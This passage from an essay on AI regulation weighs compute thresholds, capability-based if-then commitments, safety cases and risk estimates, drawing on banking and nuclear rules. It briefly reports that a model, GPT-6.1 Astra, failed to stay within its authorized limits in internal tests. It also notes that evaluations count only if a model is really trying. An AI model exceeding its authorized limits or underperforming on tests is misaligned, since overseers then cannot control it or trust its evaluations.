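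However, training compute measures danger only indirectly. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had probably used less of it for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, released a few months earlier. GPT-5 was more capable, largely because OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training. Any threshold between the two would have covered only the weaker model. The EU's threshold is probably low enough to cover both, since Epoch put even GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. So the finding shows that compute is a poor way to rank the leading models, but not that they escape the EU's rule.

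A fixed threshold also goes out of date. Epoch estimated that the computation language models need for a given ability halves every eight months. At that rate, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth as many two years later, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But cheaper computing power is a reason to raise it, because more ordinary models will cross it.

The Act allows for some of these errors. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or number of users, or change the threshold itself. Compute is therefore only the first test in a longer procedure, which is probably its best use. Like the leverage ratio, it measures total size but not what makes up the total. Developers could exploit this by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by having a model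 do more computation each time someone uses it.

### Capability thresholds

Many AI companies have rules based on what a model can do. These are often called if-then commitments, because the company names a dangerous ability and says what precautions it will take if a model has it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. Under the 2025 version, a model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them during development as well.

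GPT-6 Astra was a serious test of the framework. On 7 August 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that the unreleased model would reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and had paused any internal work on it that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at that level, as *Path to Astra* (2026) explains. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. According to Axios, it limited the most powerful cyber tools to a small group of testers.

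OpenAI thus took precautions without waiting for proof that the model was that dangerous. But reaching the Critical level did not stop the release. The release depended on whether OpenAI thought its restrictions were good enough, which a capability threshold doesn't determine. At the end of September, Reuters cited a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. That finding, like the answer to question 2 in the tree, concerns how the model behaved rather than how much it could do.

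Acting when an ability "cannot be ruled out" is much stricter than acting when tests have demonstrated it. Suppose a model fails at every one of *n* attempts to break into a system. Testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below *r* only if

(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Testers need about 300 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out 0.1%. Even then, the result holds only for the kind of attempt they tested, and only if the model was trying. A company that took "rule out" literally could never clear a capable model, so in practice someone decides how small a chance to ignore. That decision is a probability judgment, though nobody has to publish it as such.

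A company can also withdraw a commitment. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors.

In decision-tree terms, Anthropic added a question about whether it has a significant lead, and if the answer is no, it can continue. If every company adopted this rule, none would have to pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. A pause may matter most then, since companies in a close race have the least time to check their safeguards. Anthropic's argument has some force, though, because a pause by one developer may achieve little if a less careful one takes its place. Anthropic can also still choose to pause, and in August 2026 it said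 that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In Britain, operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have to write one. A developer who must make a safety case may not go ahead until it has convinced a reviewer, whereas under a threshold it may go ahead unless the model meets a condition listed in advance.

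Suppose a company has to argue that nobody can use its model to shut down a power grid. It might claim that the model lacks the ability, that safeguards would block such requests, or that staff would notice an attack in time to stop it. It then needs evidence for whichever claim it makes. If it claims that the model lacks the ability, for example, it must show that its testers would have found the ability if it existed. The decision tree for releasing a model doesn't require this, so a company could answer all three questions honestly on the basis of poor tests.

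This thoroughness makes a safety case harder to review. A reviewer can check a compute figure in an afternoon, but a safety case may run to hundreds of pages, and the company that wrote it knows far more about the model than the reviewer does. The reviewer also has to decide how much confidence to require before accepting it. The chance that the argument is flawed may matter more than anything in it, as Ord and colleagues showed for calculations of very small risks.

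People who expect a system to be safe can also write a flawed safety case without noticing. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case did not identify the danger. An official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

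A regulator can combine the two approaches by using a threshold to decide which models need a safety case. The threshold can then be crude, because a developer whose safe model is flagged by mistake has to make a safety case and accept some delay, but doesn't lose the product. A miss is still serious, since nobody will examine a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

### Rules, estimates and the people who use them

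A probability doesn't commit anyone to an action. Three people could each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, yet one might campaign for a ban, another take a job in AI safety, and the third go on building more powerful models. An if-then commitment at least specifies what a company should do, so outsiders can see when the company breaks it.

A decision rule can be based on a probability. US nuclear regulators, for example, have used a goal of less than one core-damaging accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Engineers can estimate the accident rate by combining failure rates, many of them measured, for pumps, valves and power supplies. They have no such rates for the steps by which AI might cause a catastrophe.

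A further problem is that a company calculating its own risk has a reason to understate it if a high figure would cost it money. Banks had this incentive when regulators let them use their own models, and Haldane and Madouros think the complexity gave them almost limitless scope to exploit the rules. One remedy they discuss is to give every bank the same imaginary portfolio and ask how much capital it would hold against that portfolio, as British regulators did in 2009. An AI regulator could likewise give several companies the same test results and ask each for its probability of catastrophe. Large differences would show that the figures depend heavily on who calculates them, but the companies could also agree and all be wrong.

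For similar reasons, Haldane and Madouros prefer plain prohibitions to rules that depend on a model being correct. But prohibitions can become complicated too. The consultation document for a US ban on banks trading for their own profit was 298 pages long, because regulators had to define such trading. A ban on releasing "dangerous" AI would need at least as much explanation. The trend towards complexity in banking rules has partly reversed, however. In *Regulatory complexity, uncertainty and systemic risk*, Trapanese considers the final version of the current international rules a step back towards simplicity.

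Explicit estimates are still useful to the people who write the rules. Two thresholds can be based on different probabilities of the same harm, like the budgets of the two ministries that disagreed about the chance of an AI catastrophe. If one threshold concerned biology tests and the other computing power, nobody would notice the difference in probabilities from the thresholds alone, but the people setting them would see it if they wrote down even rough estimates.

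Regulators could also let risk estimates add to the required precautions but not reduce them, as with the floors that improved the banks' models. A developer would have to add precautions if it thought its model unusually dangerous, but could not drop those the threshold requires if it thought the model unusually safe. An optimistic calculation or a few years without incident would then not be enough to weaken the rule.
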